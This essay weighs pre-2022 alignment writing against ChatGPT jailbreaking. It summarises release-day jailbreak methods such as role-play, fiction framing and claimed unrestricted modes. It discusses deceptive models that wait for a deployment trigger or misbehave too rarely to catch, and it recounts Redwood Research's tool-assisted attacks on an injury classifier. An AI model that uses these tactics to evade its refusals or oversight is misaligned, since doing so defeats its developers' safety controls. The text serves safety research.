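# What alignment writing before 2022 anticipated and missed about chatbot jailbreaking

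## What jailbreaking is, and which earlier writing it is compared with

Jailbreaking is the practice of getting a chatbot to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and a jailbreak is an input that achieves this. The word became common for chatbots in early December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, and users found ways around its refusals within a day. They wrote to it in ordinary English, with no access to the model's inner workings and mostly no need for technical skill.

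By then, researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, had written and argued for years about related problems, including attackers who search for weak points, rare failures hidden by good average behaviour, and patches that do not hold. How far they foresaw the trouble with real chatbots depends a good deal on what counts as foreseeing.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

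A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that takes some text and predicts what comes next. Developers first train it on a huge quantity of internet text, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes as plentiful and low-quality in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The trained model can continue almost any kind of text, pleasant or not, but it is not yet an assistant.

The later stages use far less text and select it more carefully. According to OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT (2022), human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned from these. OpenAI then took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In the last step,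 the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI repeated this process several times. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A refusal is one of the answers that such training makes probable. In *A new AI game*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) asked ChatGPT for ideas for crimes. It replied that it could not help, that crime is against the law, and that he might talk to a friend or a professional if he felt upset. RLHF had made such a reply more likely than a list of crimes, but it had not necessarily removed the ability to write the list. NIST notes more generally that attackers can target these later stages of training to recover abilities that the developer meant to curb.

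OpenAI also ran a separate filter over the conversation, and expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some harmless content. It listed sensitivity to phrasing among the model's other limitations. ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly after the user slightly reworded the question. OpenAI presented this as an accuracy problem, but it matters for refusals too, since a user can reword a request until the model complies.

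### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and adversarial examples

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Prompt injection is an attack on the user by someone else. For example, a person might ask an assistant to summarise a web page in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to send off the person's private files. NIST traces this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, much as in SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

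Writers do not use the terms jailbreaking and prompt injection consistently. Willison coined the term prompt injection in September 2022, and *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves his wording, in which prompt injection joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two. In his note *Adversarial Machine Learning*, he wrote that NIST had also confused them, by filing jailbreaking under prompt injection in an earlier edition of its taxonomy. The 2025 edition classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks and has a separate class, indirect prompt injection, for instructions that arrive in outside material. The comparison with earlier writing counts only this indirect form as prompt injection, because there the user is the target and not the attacker.

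Both are younger than the adversarial example, an input that someone chooses to make a model fail. Research on adversarial examples developed around image classifiers. Given an image x with correct label y and a classifier f, the attacker looks for an alteration δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, while keeping the size of δ below a small limit ε. A formula called a p-norm measures that size. With p = ∞, the limit applies to each pixel separately, and with p = 2, it applies to the combined change over the whole image. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference between the two images, but the classifier still gets the altered one wrong.

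A jailbreak fits the broad definition but not the narrow one, because the attacker's text does not have to resemble a harmless original. It can be as long and as odd as the attacker likes, and anyone can read it. The outcome also differs, since the classifier makes a mistake, whereas a jailbroken chatbot may answer the forbidden question competently. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda for machine learning, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) had already warned their field against fixating on small perturbations. They pointed out that a malicious program does not have to look like a harmless one to get past a detector. They also urged more study of attackers who can submit inputs and read outputs but see nothing in between, which describes the position of ChatGPT's users fairly well.

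### The first days of ChatGPT

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gathered the early methods in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, several of which were circulating by the end of the first day. Users wrapped a request in fiction, asked for the answer as a poem, or had the model play a role. Some told it that it was in a special mode without the usual restrictions. Others asked for an example of bad behaviour, supposedly to help make models safer. Sometimes users only had to insist politely after a refusal, and one user got the model to propose jailbreaks against itself. Some pretexts failed, such as wanting a novel to be accurate. Mowshowitz also saw signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards.

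On 4 December, Willison had described a game in which the player bluntly asks the model for ideas for crimes, is refused, and then tries to persuade it to answer. He found that starting this way made the model significantly harder to trick, because earlier messages are part of the text from which it predicts its next reply, but he still succeeded. He said his intuition was that such workarounds could not be fixed.

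In its launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and invited users to report problems. The company said it was particularly interested in harmful outputs under "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", though most of the early excitement was about adversarial use. Observers have since disagreed about whether the jailbreaks surprised OpenAI.

### The earlier writing

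The oldest idea in the comparison comes from computer security. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card to fill in with the address where the company should mail them. His friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. He argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how things can be made to fail.

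Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this to AI. His fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) describes a system that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the system misbehave, that is one in 10^2300, and trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. An intelligent adversary who understands the system may still find one. On this view, the adversary's malice matters less than the fact that something is selecting for failure.

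The same dialogue separates the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia". Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks them, for example by hiding the password file, encrypting it, and hiding the key somewhere else. Someone with the security mindset has the computer store only a one-way hash of the password, a scrambled form that can be used to check a password but not to recover it, so it matters much less who reads the file. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a sequel published a day later, discussed how important this way of thinking is for wholly new kinds of system.

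The adversary in Yudkowsky's writing was usually an AI rather than a person. In *AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, an explanatory website he wrote for in the mid-2010s, the AI itself searches for unforeseen ways to score well on whatever goal its designers gave it. According to the page, a bridge builder needs a design that stands up, while a security engineer needs one that withstands every attack within the opponents' reach, and a record of failed attacks does not prove that the next will fail. A commenter on the page objected that Yudkowsky often applied this idea where no intelligent adversary yet existed. The objection does not apply to jailbreaks, since ChatGPT had human adversaries from its first day, although the adversary that most worried Yudkowsky was the AI itself.

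Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI for part of these years, wrote a series of posts from 2016 on about how to train systems that must never fail badly. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. As a remedy, he explored adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system fail, add them to its training data, and repeat. He expected serious problems with this method and did not think it could be enough on its own. In the same line of work, Evan Hubinger asked in 2019 how developers could find the situations in which a model that had acquired its own aims during training would misbehave.

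A more practical strand begins with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper is about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended, and its running example is an office-cleaning robot. Security and abuse appear only in a list of related topics. A footnote distinguishes "security", where an adversary attacks a legitimate system, from "abuse", where an adversary controls a system and uses it to attack others. A jailbreak has elements of both, since the user attacks the model to get its help. Amodei and colleagues also judged that systems that only output recommendations to people, such as speech systems, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". They did mention that a language model might produce offensive text while confident that nothing was wrong with it, but their example involved unfamiliar inputs rather than a user trying to cause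 the failure.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* followed five years later and treated adversaries and malicious users as a separate topic. The two papers share two authors. One of them, John Schulman of OpenAI, is also credited in the ChatGPT launch post, so there was some overlap between the people who wrote about these problems and those who built the chatbots.

### Three periods and a test

Texts from before 2022 can fully count as anticipating jailbreaking. Texts from after ChatGPT's release can explain jailbreaks, sometimes very well, but they came too late to predict that jailbreaks would occur.

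The months from January to November 2022 need their own column because an author writing then could observe part of what an author in 2016 had to imagine. Grouping the two together would give the later author too much credit for foresight. Nobody had yet seen how people used ChatGPT, but OpenAI already had InstructGPT, a sibling model whose training methods it later used for ChatGPT. In August, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, discussed an attempt to train a story-writing model so thoroughly that it would never introduce a new injury. On 12 September, Willison published his first post on prompt injection, about attacks on the language model GPT-3. The boundary is imprecise, since GPT-3 dates from 2020 and was already available to Hendrycks and colleagues.

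A text from before 2022 anticipated jailbreaking to the extent that it identified the mechanism (how the failure happens), the attacker, the severity (how much harm follows) or the remedy, specifically enough that it could have been wrong. A text can do well on one of these and badly on another.

MIRI's 2017 dialogue includes the remark that adversaries on the internet can find "special, weird interactions" that the programmers never thought of. This describes an attacker searching through possible inputs, which is true of jailbreaks but also of nearly every other attack on software, and it doesn't specify how severe the problem would be. The remark would have been just as true if ChatGPT had resisted jailbreaks for a year, so it deserves little credit as a prediction. The accompanying arithmetic is even somewhat misleading as a description of chatbots. In it, bad inputs are extremely rare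 and the adversary has to understand the system, but ChatGPT's bad inputs were common enough for amateurs to stumble on in an afternoon, though Yudkowsky meant the numbers as an illustration about software in general. The advice on remedies, to remove a dangerous assumption instead of guarding it, is more substantive.

Hendrycks and colleagues made a prediction that could more easily have been wrong. They wrote that future models may, "when prompted carefully", make it seamless to produce harmful or illegal content, such as instructions for building bombs. The prediction would have failed if models had learned too little to be useful, or if careful prompting had made no difference. The passage names a mechanism and a kind of harm, and implies that the attacker is a user. It proposes scanning models for hazardous abilities and then preventing or removing them, but cautions that an ability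 that seems gone may only be obscured. That caution is close to the problem with refusals. However, the passage is concerned with abilities that developers don't know about. It does not describe a developer who knows about an ability and trains the model to refuse, after which users talk it out of refusing. The word "may" also weakens the prediction, which has no date or probability.

Readers with hindsight give earlier writing too much credit, because the literature is large and they can nearly always find a sentence in it that fits what happened. "Adversary" now suggests a person typing into a chat window, but the author may have meant a superintelligent machine. The hash example is also easy to over-read. RLHF closely resembles hiding the password file, because the forbidden knowledge stays in the model, and Mowshowitz drew that lesson from the release-day jailbreaks: "No amount of output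 tuning will take that capability away." But he had already seen the jailbreaks, and a 2017 text should be credited with the same thought only if the thought appears there. The sentences that turned out badly also have to count, including the one about speech systems and their limited potential for harm.

The comparison can also be too strict. No one writing in 2016 used the word "jailbreak" in its present sense, but a text about self-driving cars may still describe the mechanism exactly. Most of these authors were also concerned with systems far more powerful than the ChatGPT of 2022, so leaving out chatbots was not by itself a mistake.

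## Training against an adversary, as argued from 2016 to 2021

Christiano described his version of adversarial training in two posts in May 2016, one on red teams and the other *Learning with catastrophes*. A red team is a group of people, or a program, that tries to find a system's failures before others do. Christiano proposed that a red team attack the system during training, and that the system learn from every attack that succeeds. Chatbot developers later did much the same with jailbreaks, so his account of the method's limits matters here as much as the method.

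### The training procedure

Christiano described an agent that acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. He assumed that during training the developers can consult an oracle that tells them whether any given transcript is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle could be a quality-assurance analyst. For a powerful one, he wanted a team of people and AI systems more competent than the agent, because a person alone might not notice what was wrong. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can start before the agent has done anything in the real world. Once the agent is acting, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophe means the method has failed.

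With unlimited computing power, the developers would run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever a run ended in catastrophe, they would add its transcript to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and restart the search. They would let the agent act only after a full search had found no catastrophes.

Nobody can search every environment. Christiano therefore replaced the search with a game between the agent and an adversary, a second learner that plays the part of the environment:

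1. The agent and the adversary take turns to move, which produces a transcript.
2. If the transcript is catastrophic, the adversary wins. The developers add the transcript to the agent's data with a reward of −1 and to the adversary's data with a reward of +1, and the count of games goes back to zero.
3. If the transcript is not catastrophic, they add it to the adversary's data with a reward of −1, and the next game begins.
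4. After N games in a row without a catastrophe, the agent goes on to a real episode.

This is a minimax problem. Let θ stand for the agent's adjustable parameters and x for a situation that the adversary can create, and let C(θ, x) be 1 if the agent behaves catastrophically in x and 0 otherwise. The procedure tries to solve

min over θ of [ max over x of C(θ, x) ].

The adversary chooses x to maximise C, and training adjusts θ to minimise that maximum. Ordinary training minimises an average, so a failure in one situation out of a billion barely affects the result. In the minimax problem, the same failure makes the whole expression equal 1. Developers want it to equal 0 and, among the values of θ that achieve this, they want one that also earns a high reward.

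Christiano counted a failure as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in response to plausible observations, meaning ones we have a right to expect it to handle. A carmaker can use this condition to exclude situations that never occur on the road, but the developer of a public chatbot can exclude much less, since a user can type anything.

### Why the procedure should end

Christiano assumed that the agent can learn a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that never leads to catastrophe whatever the environment does. A competent learner makes only a limited number of mistakes before it does as well as the best such policy. Each catastrophe the search finds is one of those mistakes, so the search can succeed only a limited number of times. Christiano put the limit at the time the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

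In a toy version, suppose the agent has 1,000 policies, at least one of which is safe, and permanently drops any policy that causes a catastrophe. The search can then find at most 999 catastrophes. Neural networks are not trained by eliminating policies from a list. Training on one failure may leave similar failures in place (Yudkowsky's "nearest unblocked strategy" is a version of this worry) or disturb something the network had already learned. Christiano acknowledged in 2018 that adversarial training might converge slowly or never, though he thought this less likely to be fatal than the difficulty of finding the failures.

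A commenter on *Learning with catastrophes* also objected to the assumption that a safe policy exists. If the environment can do anything and the oracle looks only at outcomes, the environment can cause a catastrophe regardless of what the agent does, so the oracle would have to judge the agent's decisions as well. For chatbots the assumption holds almost trivially, because a model that refuses every request never gives anyone dangerous instructions, but such a model is useless. Christiano's procedure aims to match the best policy that never fails, and for a chatbot that policy might be much less helpful than users want. The convergence argument does not show how much helpfulness would be lost.

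More importantly, the argument relies on the exhaustive search. With a real adversary, the procedure stops once the adversary loses N games in a row. An adversary that would win one game in a hundred would still lose 300 in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. Playing more games lowers this figure, but it covers only the attacks that this adversary would try. Christiano could only hope that if the adversary failed to produce a catastrophe, the real world would not produce one either.

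A technical follow-up, *Online Learning 2*, gave clear conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes, but conceded that they seemed very tricky to meet. One condition is a separate training phase in which failures do no harm. This condition would not hold if a system escaped from its training simulation.

### Failures that a red team cannot find

As Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte example illustrates, no red team can try every possible input, so it has to guess where the failures are.

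A red team would miss some failures even if it knew where to look. The 2016 example was a system that misbehaves only when its input contains a hash collision. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and a collision is two different texts that give the same string. With a good hash function, anyone can check a collision quickly, but nobody knows how to find one in a reasonable time, so the red team cannot write the input that would expose the failure.

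Christiano later gave a similar example using RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A model could behave well until it sees those factors, then behave badly. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still have no way to trigger the failure during training. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) generalised the point to any trigger that is easier to recognise than to produce. One of his examples was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In 2019 an adversary could not even show that such a proof existed.

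In February 2018, Christiano illustrated the more ordinary difficulty by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. If we count from the start of the search, a year is enough to find 24 failures, because it has about 31.5 million seconds, which is between 2^24 and 2^25. A thousandfold increase in effort adds only about ten more, because 1,000 is close to 2^10. Christiano expected nature to be many times more complex than any training procedure, and so to expose failures that the developers had missed.

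A large public has a similar advantage. Under the same assumption, one searcher would take about 1,090 years to find the 35th failure, but a million people who divided the work perfectly would find it in less than ten hours. The exact figures mean little, because real users duplicate one another's efforts and the 2^N rule was not measured. But they show how a developer could search very hard and still miss failures that its users find soon after release.

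The supposition fits ChatGPT's release day less well, since some methods that worked that day were as simple as asking for a story. On the 2^N curve, failures this easy to find are the ones the developer should have found first. Either OpenAI had not searched hard for them, or it had found them and training had not removed them. In his example, Christiano considers only the effort of finding failures and assumes that developers can fix each one they find.

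He also suggested ways to make the adversary's job easier. Researchers could use interpretability tools, which partly reveal what happens inside a network, to point the adversary toward likely failures. They could make the adversary more capable, or make the system's inputs easier to fake. They could also let the adversary directly alter some of the model's internal computation. They would have to limit these changes, because an adversary with enough control can make any model fail.

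### The argument with Wei Dai

Later in 2016, Christiano argued that security problems are basically the same as control problems, by which he meant problems of keeping AI systems doing what people want. He expected the technical issues to appear first as security problems, and thought researchers should describe them that way because it sounded less exotic. He credited much of this view to someone at OpenAI.

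Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime participant in these discussions, thought that controlling AI might be hopeless if it required a system to withstand every input an adversary could devise, though he hoped he was wrong. Christiano answered that he would settle for withstanding adversaries no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. Dai did not see how this made things easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system, proving it secure or finding its vulnerabilities before the adversary does. The first would require a formal definition of "no smarter than the best AI", and the second would fail against anyone even slightly smarter than the defender.

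Christiano said adversarial training, perhaps with something like his red teams, was the only approach still in contention. Dai replied that any red team can find and remove only the classes of vulnerability that its particular abilities allow. Another AI built with the same resources might have different abilities and find a class the red team had missed. Dai also doubted the human judge who teaches the red team what a catastrophe looks like, because the judge would not be able to recognise some catastrophes.

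Christiano did not claim to have a solution. He hoped to make bad inputs steadily harder to find by repeating some process until nobody would meet one in practice. He thought the difficulty of finding a bad input was a better measure than the share of all inputs that are bad. It is also more useful for jailbreaks, because bad inputs could be a tiny share of all possible text and still be easy to find if people know to try role-play. He added that the process would never fix vulnerabilities that learning itself introduces, which needed separate treatment.

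Dai's objection holds up well. It applies to human attackers as well as AI ones, and it would have been wrong if a modest red team had found every important class of failure. Christiano also deserves credit for his forecast about the order of events, because jailbreaking turned the question of whether models follow their developers' intentions into a security problem. But another commenter raised an exception at the time. An AI might fail only when it sees a certain password, and outside attackers who don't know the password would have trouble triggering the failure. Such problems need not show up first as security problems, so early experience with attackers might not reveal them.

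### Malign and benign failures

By 2018, Christiano had narrowed the kind of failure he most wanted to rule out to malign failures, in which a system remains competent but uses its intelligence to pursue a goal nobody intended. He distinguished these from benign failures, in which the system performs poorly because it meets a situation it does not know how to handle. He compared benign failures to ordinary security holes, which let people harm one another but do not systematically work against human values. He thought malign failures do work against those values, and could threaten humanity's survival even without an outside attacker or some other dangerous technology.

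Jailbreaks are mostly benign failures, though they don't fit the category neatly. A jailbroken chatbot may answer the forbidden question competently, which sounds malign, but the goal comes from the user, and Christiano specifically counted behaviour that serves an outside attacker as benign. The model is incompetent at judging when to refuse.

He considered benign failures important, but thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. This is probably the closest he came to forecasting that jailbreaks would persist. That view would have been wrong if developers had managed to train systems that no outsider could misuse. It also gave him a reason to concentrate on something else.

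Christiano was optimistic about malign failures because he thought a network's behaviour becomes intelligent only through practice on the training data, so any part of the network capable of clever misbehaviour must have been active during training. Researchers who understood what the network was doing during training might therefore find the danger without having to imagine every future input. He offered an analogy, which he admitted was weird, about aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. Judging by behaviour alone, the aliens might conclude that humans always solve the problems faithfully. If they could look inside people's heads, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise.

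The argument about practice also applies to chatbots, but it is less reassuring there. Long before a chatbot learns to refuse, its first stage of training gives it extensive practice at continuing all kinds of text, so a jailbreak can draw on abilities that are already well developed.

### Describing a bad input without producing it

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* addressed the problem of inputs that no adversary can produce. It came out of research at OpenAI under Christiano's mentorship. In relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano had proposed, the adversary only has to describe a bad input. For example, it could specify "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. Hubinger called such a description a pseudo-input.

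The model must then behave acceptably on everything that fits the description. Acceptable behaviour is a lower standard than good performance, and a model can meet it even if it makes an honest mistake or does nothing interesting. Christiano had set two conditions for a useful set of descriptions. A model must be able to behave acceptably on all of them fairly easily, and if it would misbehave on any of them, the adversary must be able to find one easily. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably on those inputs.

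Hubinger preferred to weigh each description by how likely it is to come true. If α is a description, the chance that the model misbehaves on an input after release is approximately

max over α of [ P(α) × P(misbehaviour | α) ].

For example, if α fits one conversation in 10,000 and the model would misbehave in half of those, the product is one in 20,000. The product cannot exceed the true chance of misbehaviour, and it is close to that chance when a single description covers most of the failures. Training would penalise the model in proportion to the product. A stronger overseer, such as a person assisted by the model, would estimate both probabilities.

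The overseer cannot run the model on an input that nobody can write, so it has to infer from the model's internals what the model would do. Hubinger concluded that the approach had little chance without much better transparency, the ability to see how a model reaches its outputs. After ChatGPT's release, researchers tried a more direct form of relaxation, in which the adversary changes the model's internal activity without needing an input that would cause the change. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, also published after the release, suggested estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour directly, because a deceptive model might make mistakes too rarely for adversarial training to catch them.

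Jailbreaks mostly do not need the relaxation, since people can write the inputs. A description such as "a forbidden request inside a story" might still be useful, because it covers many prompts at once. But Hubinger's more relevant contribution for chatbots is a simple calculation about failures that occur at random. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in all n of its training trials and then faces m trials after release, and each trial carries the same unknown chance of failure. If every value of that chance was equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure after release is

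m / (m + n + 1).

After a million clean trials, the risk of at least one failure is about 1% over 10,000 uses, 50% over a million, and 99% over 99 million. Hubinger noted that the risk is small only if the system faces far fewer trials in use than it did in training. A popular chatbot may well face far more, and the formula does not account for users who are trying to make it fail.

### Low stakes and high stakes

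A failure after release matters less if the developer can recover from it. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) called a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In a high-stakes setting, a single failure can be a disaster that retraining comes too late to prevent.

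When stakes are low, developers can train on the decisions that come up in practice and do not have to anticipate the difficult cases. If the inputs change, the system may do badly until it adapts through continued retraining, but the losses are small.

Christiano gave a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the delay before the system can learn from a decision (counted in decisions), and T the total number of decisions. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a fully aligned model, to grow no faster than

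ρ × k × √T.

Ignoring constant factors, with ρ = 1 and k = 10, the total loss is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The average keeps falling, but the guarantee is worthless if ρk is large compared with everything at stake. Such a bound has been proved for one simple class of learning problems. Neural networks fall outside that class, and Christiano relied on informal reasons to expect something similar for them.

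On this definition, most of the jailbreaks of December 2022 were low-stakes failures. OpenAI could read reports of them and retrain the model, and a rude poem did little damage in the meantime. A jailbreak that gave someone usable help with a weapon would be a high-stakes failure, because retraining could not undo the help. Whether a chatbot is in a low-stakes setting can therefore depend on the request. Low stakes for each request do not guarantee safety, because, as Christiano pointed out, things can deteriorate in a thousand small steps, none of which people understand.

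He roughly split the alignment problem into low-stakes alignment and handling catastrophes, and worked on the first because he could define it more precisely. Daniel Ziegler of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said on the AXRP podcast that this split motivated the group's attempt to apply adversarial training to a language model. That work became *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022).

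### The attackers and inputs these authors pictured

According to *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), alignment researchers most often think about cases where the AI they are training works against them, and only sometimes about cases where other AIs or people do. The work from these years largely fits this description. The adversary in *Learning with catastrophes* is a program that stands in for the world. In his exchange with Christiano, Dai worried about AIs that would outsmart the red team. Hubinger's hardest cases involve a model that behaves well in training and waits for a sign that training is over. Christiano mentioned outside attackers and connected AI control with computer security, but neither he nor Hubinger studied in detail the case of a customer who wants the model's help with something forbidden.

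They also worried mostly about inputs that were rare or hard to construct, such as a hash collision or the factors of an enormous number. Such an input might take years of computing to find, and would then trigger behaviour that nobody had known about. ChatGPT's first jailbreakers used stories and role-plays in plain English to get behaviour that OpenAI already knew about and had trained the model to refuse.

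## The injury-classifier experiment of 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021, Redwood Research began trying adversarial training on a real language model, in a project that Christiano had proposed. The team deliberately chose a small problem, which was to make a model continue stories without ever adding an injury. Redwood hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never failed. The design predates 2022, but the results came out between May and September 2022, so they fall in the middle period.

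### The story generator and its filter

The system in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* had two parts, a generator and a classifier. The generator read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. It was a version of GPT-Neo, a freely available language model, that Redwood had trained further on stories from FanFiction.net. Redwood used only the first files in alphabetical order, so the training data included a great many stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider. The classifier, a much smaller model, read all four sentences and estimated the probability that someone was injured in the fourth. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, stopping after 100 attempts.

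Redwood used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes because people without special training can recognise them and because small models could handle the task reasonably well. A sentence failed if it introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an existing injury was worse than it had seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, as did illness and death. The borderline cases still filled eight pages. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a blogger's account of the project, injuries to vampires counted but injuries to zombies did not.

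Redwood trained a baseline classifier on about 166,000 story snippets that contractors had labeled as containing an injury or not. It then set the system to reject any sentence if the classifier estimated more than about a 0.2% chance that it contained an injury. This also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but human raters noticed almost no loss of quality.

That caution would probably be a bigger problem in a chatbot. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, said on AXRP that a story can go in many directions, so the system can usually find another acceptable sentence. He expected a bigger loss on tasks that require a particular outcome. A person who asks a chatbot a chemistry question wants that question answered, and a filter that blocks a quarter of harmless answers would soon annoy people. Even in fiction, the filter favoured evasive text. In one example from Astral Codex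 Ten, the only continuation of a nuclear-bomb scene that passed was a note from the story's author to the readers.

### Three kinds of attack

In the first attack, contractors without special tools wrote snippets on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet once it scored below 5% and they believed it still described an injury. Other contractors checked the resulting 1,492 training examples and found an injury in only 46%.

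The second attack was mostly automatic. GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets, changing names and details, and Redwood kept the versions that the classifier accepted. This produced 12,514 more examples, but the people who checked them found an injury in only 21%, presumably because many of the paraphrases had lost it.

For the third attack, Redwood built a rewriting tool. Contractors started with a snippet that already contained an injury, and the tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking a word listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. The contractor had to choose replacements that kept the injury in the text. In one logged attack, on a scene about searching rubble for bodies, the score fell from 67% to 0.2% in 23 minutes. The tool produced 4,904 training examples, 62% of them injurious.

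Redwood relied on people because no program could determine whether a rewritten text still described an injury. Ziegler said on AXRP that if another model could do this reliably, Redwood should have used it as the classifier.

The contractors could write the fourth sentence themselves, along with the first three, even if the generator would almost never have produced it. Redwood allowed this partly for convenience and partly because it expected a powerful misaligned AI might one day try to get around its own filters. In this respect, the contractors had an easier job than someone jailbreaking a chatbot, who controls only the request and has to get the model to write the answer.

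Redwood retrained the classifier on the examples as they came in. It trained four classifiers for the final comparison. The first was the baseline, and each of the next three added the examples from one more attack to the training data. Contractors then used the tool to attack all four in random order over 14 days. In a smaller experiment, they attacked the first and last without the tool. The table compares these two classifiers, with 95% intervals in brackets where available.

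| Measure | Baseline | After training on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| Injurious sentences per 100,000 after filtering | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed, with or without the tool. The last classifier also rejected most of the texts that had beaten the earlier ones. The texts that beat the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that retraining had introduced few new weaknesses. This is encouraging for Christiano's method, since its convergence argument would fail if every round of retraining created new weaknesses.

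Doubling the attacker's time is still a small gain for a method meant to make failures practically impossible to find. Starting from 13 minutes, the time would have to double about 13 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. The first doubling took almost 19,000 added examples, and the experiment does not show how many the next would take.

### Random failures and determined attackers

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the generator's continuations described someone being injured. The baseline classifier, with its cautious threshold, reduced this 800-fold to about 0.003%, before any adversarial training. After adversarial training with all three attacks, the estimate was 0.0022%, not a meaningful improvement. The test set contained 2,447 injurious texts among 100,033, and each classifier missed two.

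The estimates in the table are not simply misses divided by texts. In the middle of a sword fight, the generator may propose many injurious sentences before one passes, and each gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Redwood corrected for this by giving each three-sentence opening x the weight w(x) = 1/p(x), where p(x) is the share of its continuations that the classifier accepts. If c(x, y) is 1 when the continuation y injures someone and 0 otherwise, the failure rate, summed over the accepted texts, is

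Σ w(x) c(x, y) / Σ w(x).

If only one in 20 continuations of an opening passes, that opening therefore counts 20 times. A single miss on such an opening can change the estimate substantially, and Redwood warned that the true uncertainty was probably larger than its intervals showed.

Even a perfectly measured failure rate would be a poor guide to how quickly an attacker could find a failure. At 3 failures in 100,000, someone reading the system's output at random would need to read about 33,000 sentences on average to find an injury, which would take more than 90 hours at ten seconds a sentence. A contractor with the tool beat the same classifier in 13 minutes, and one without it took 20.

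The gap supports Christiano's point to Dai that how hard it is to find a bad input is a better measure than how common bad inputs are. Retraining also doubled the time attackers needed to find a bad input without detectably changing how often the classifier failed on random inputs.

Ziegler said on AXRP that he wanted both measures because they loosely matched two strategies open to a deceptive model. It could wait for a sign that training was over, or misbehave too rarely for tests to catch it. A person asking a chatbot for something forbidden fits neither strategy, though their requests are much more like the work of Redwood's contractors than like a random sample of stories.

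### The retrospective

Redwood's first announcement presented the project as a success. In September 2022, Ziegler, writing as dmz, withdrew much of that claim in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). He wrote that the original tone had been "too positive" and that the project had fallen well short of its target. The system still failed on random samples, and adversarial training had not lowered the random failure rate or removed the most blatant failures.

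After publication, Nate Thomas, a co-author of the paper, used the rewriting tool and found a blatant failure in about 40 minutes. The text moves from a tender scene with flowers to a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and then to patrol boats and night-time spying. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass. Astral Codex Ten describes several similar texts that open gently, include a very brief and bizarre act of violence, and then seem to switch to another genre, such as spam. In a different kind of example, a character sits in a fireplace and lets the flames lap at his flesh, and the phrasing is so soothing that a human reader might miss the injury too.

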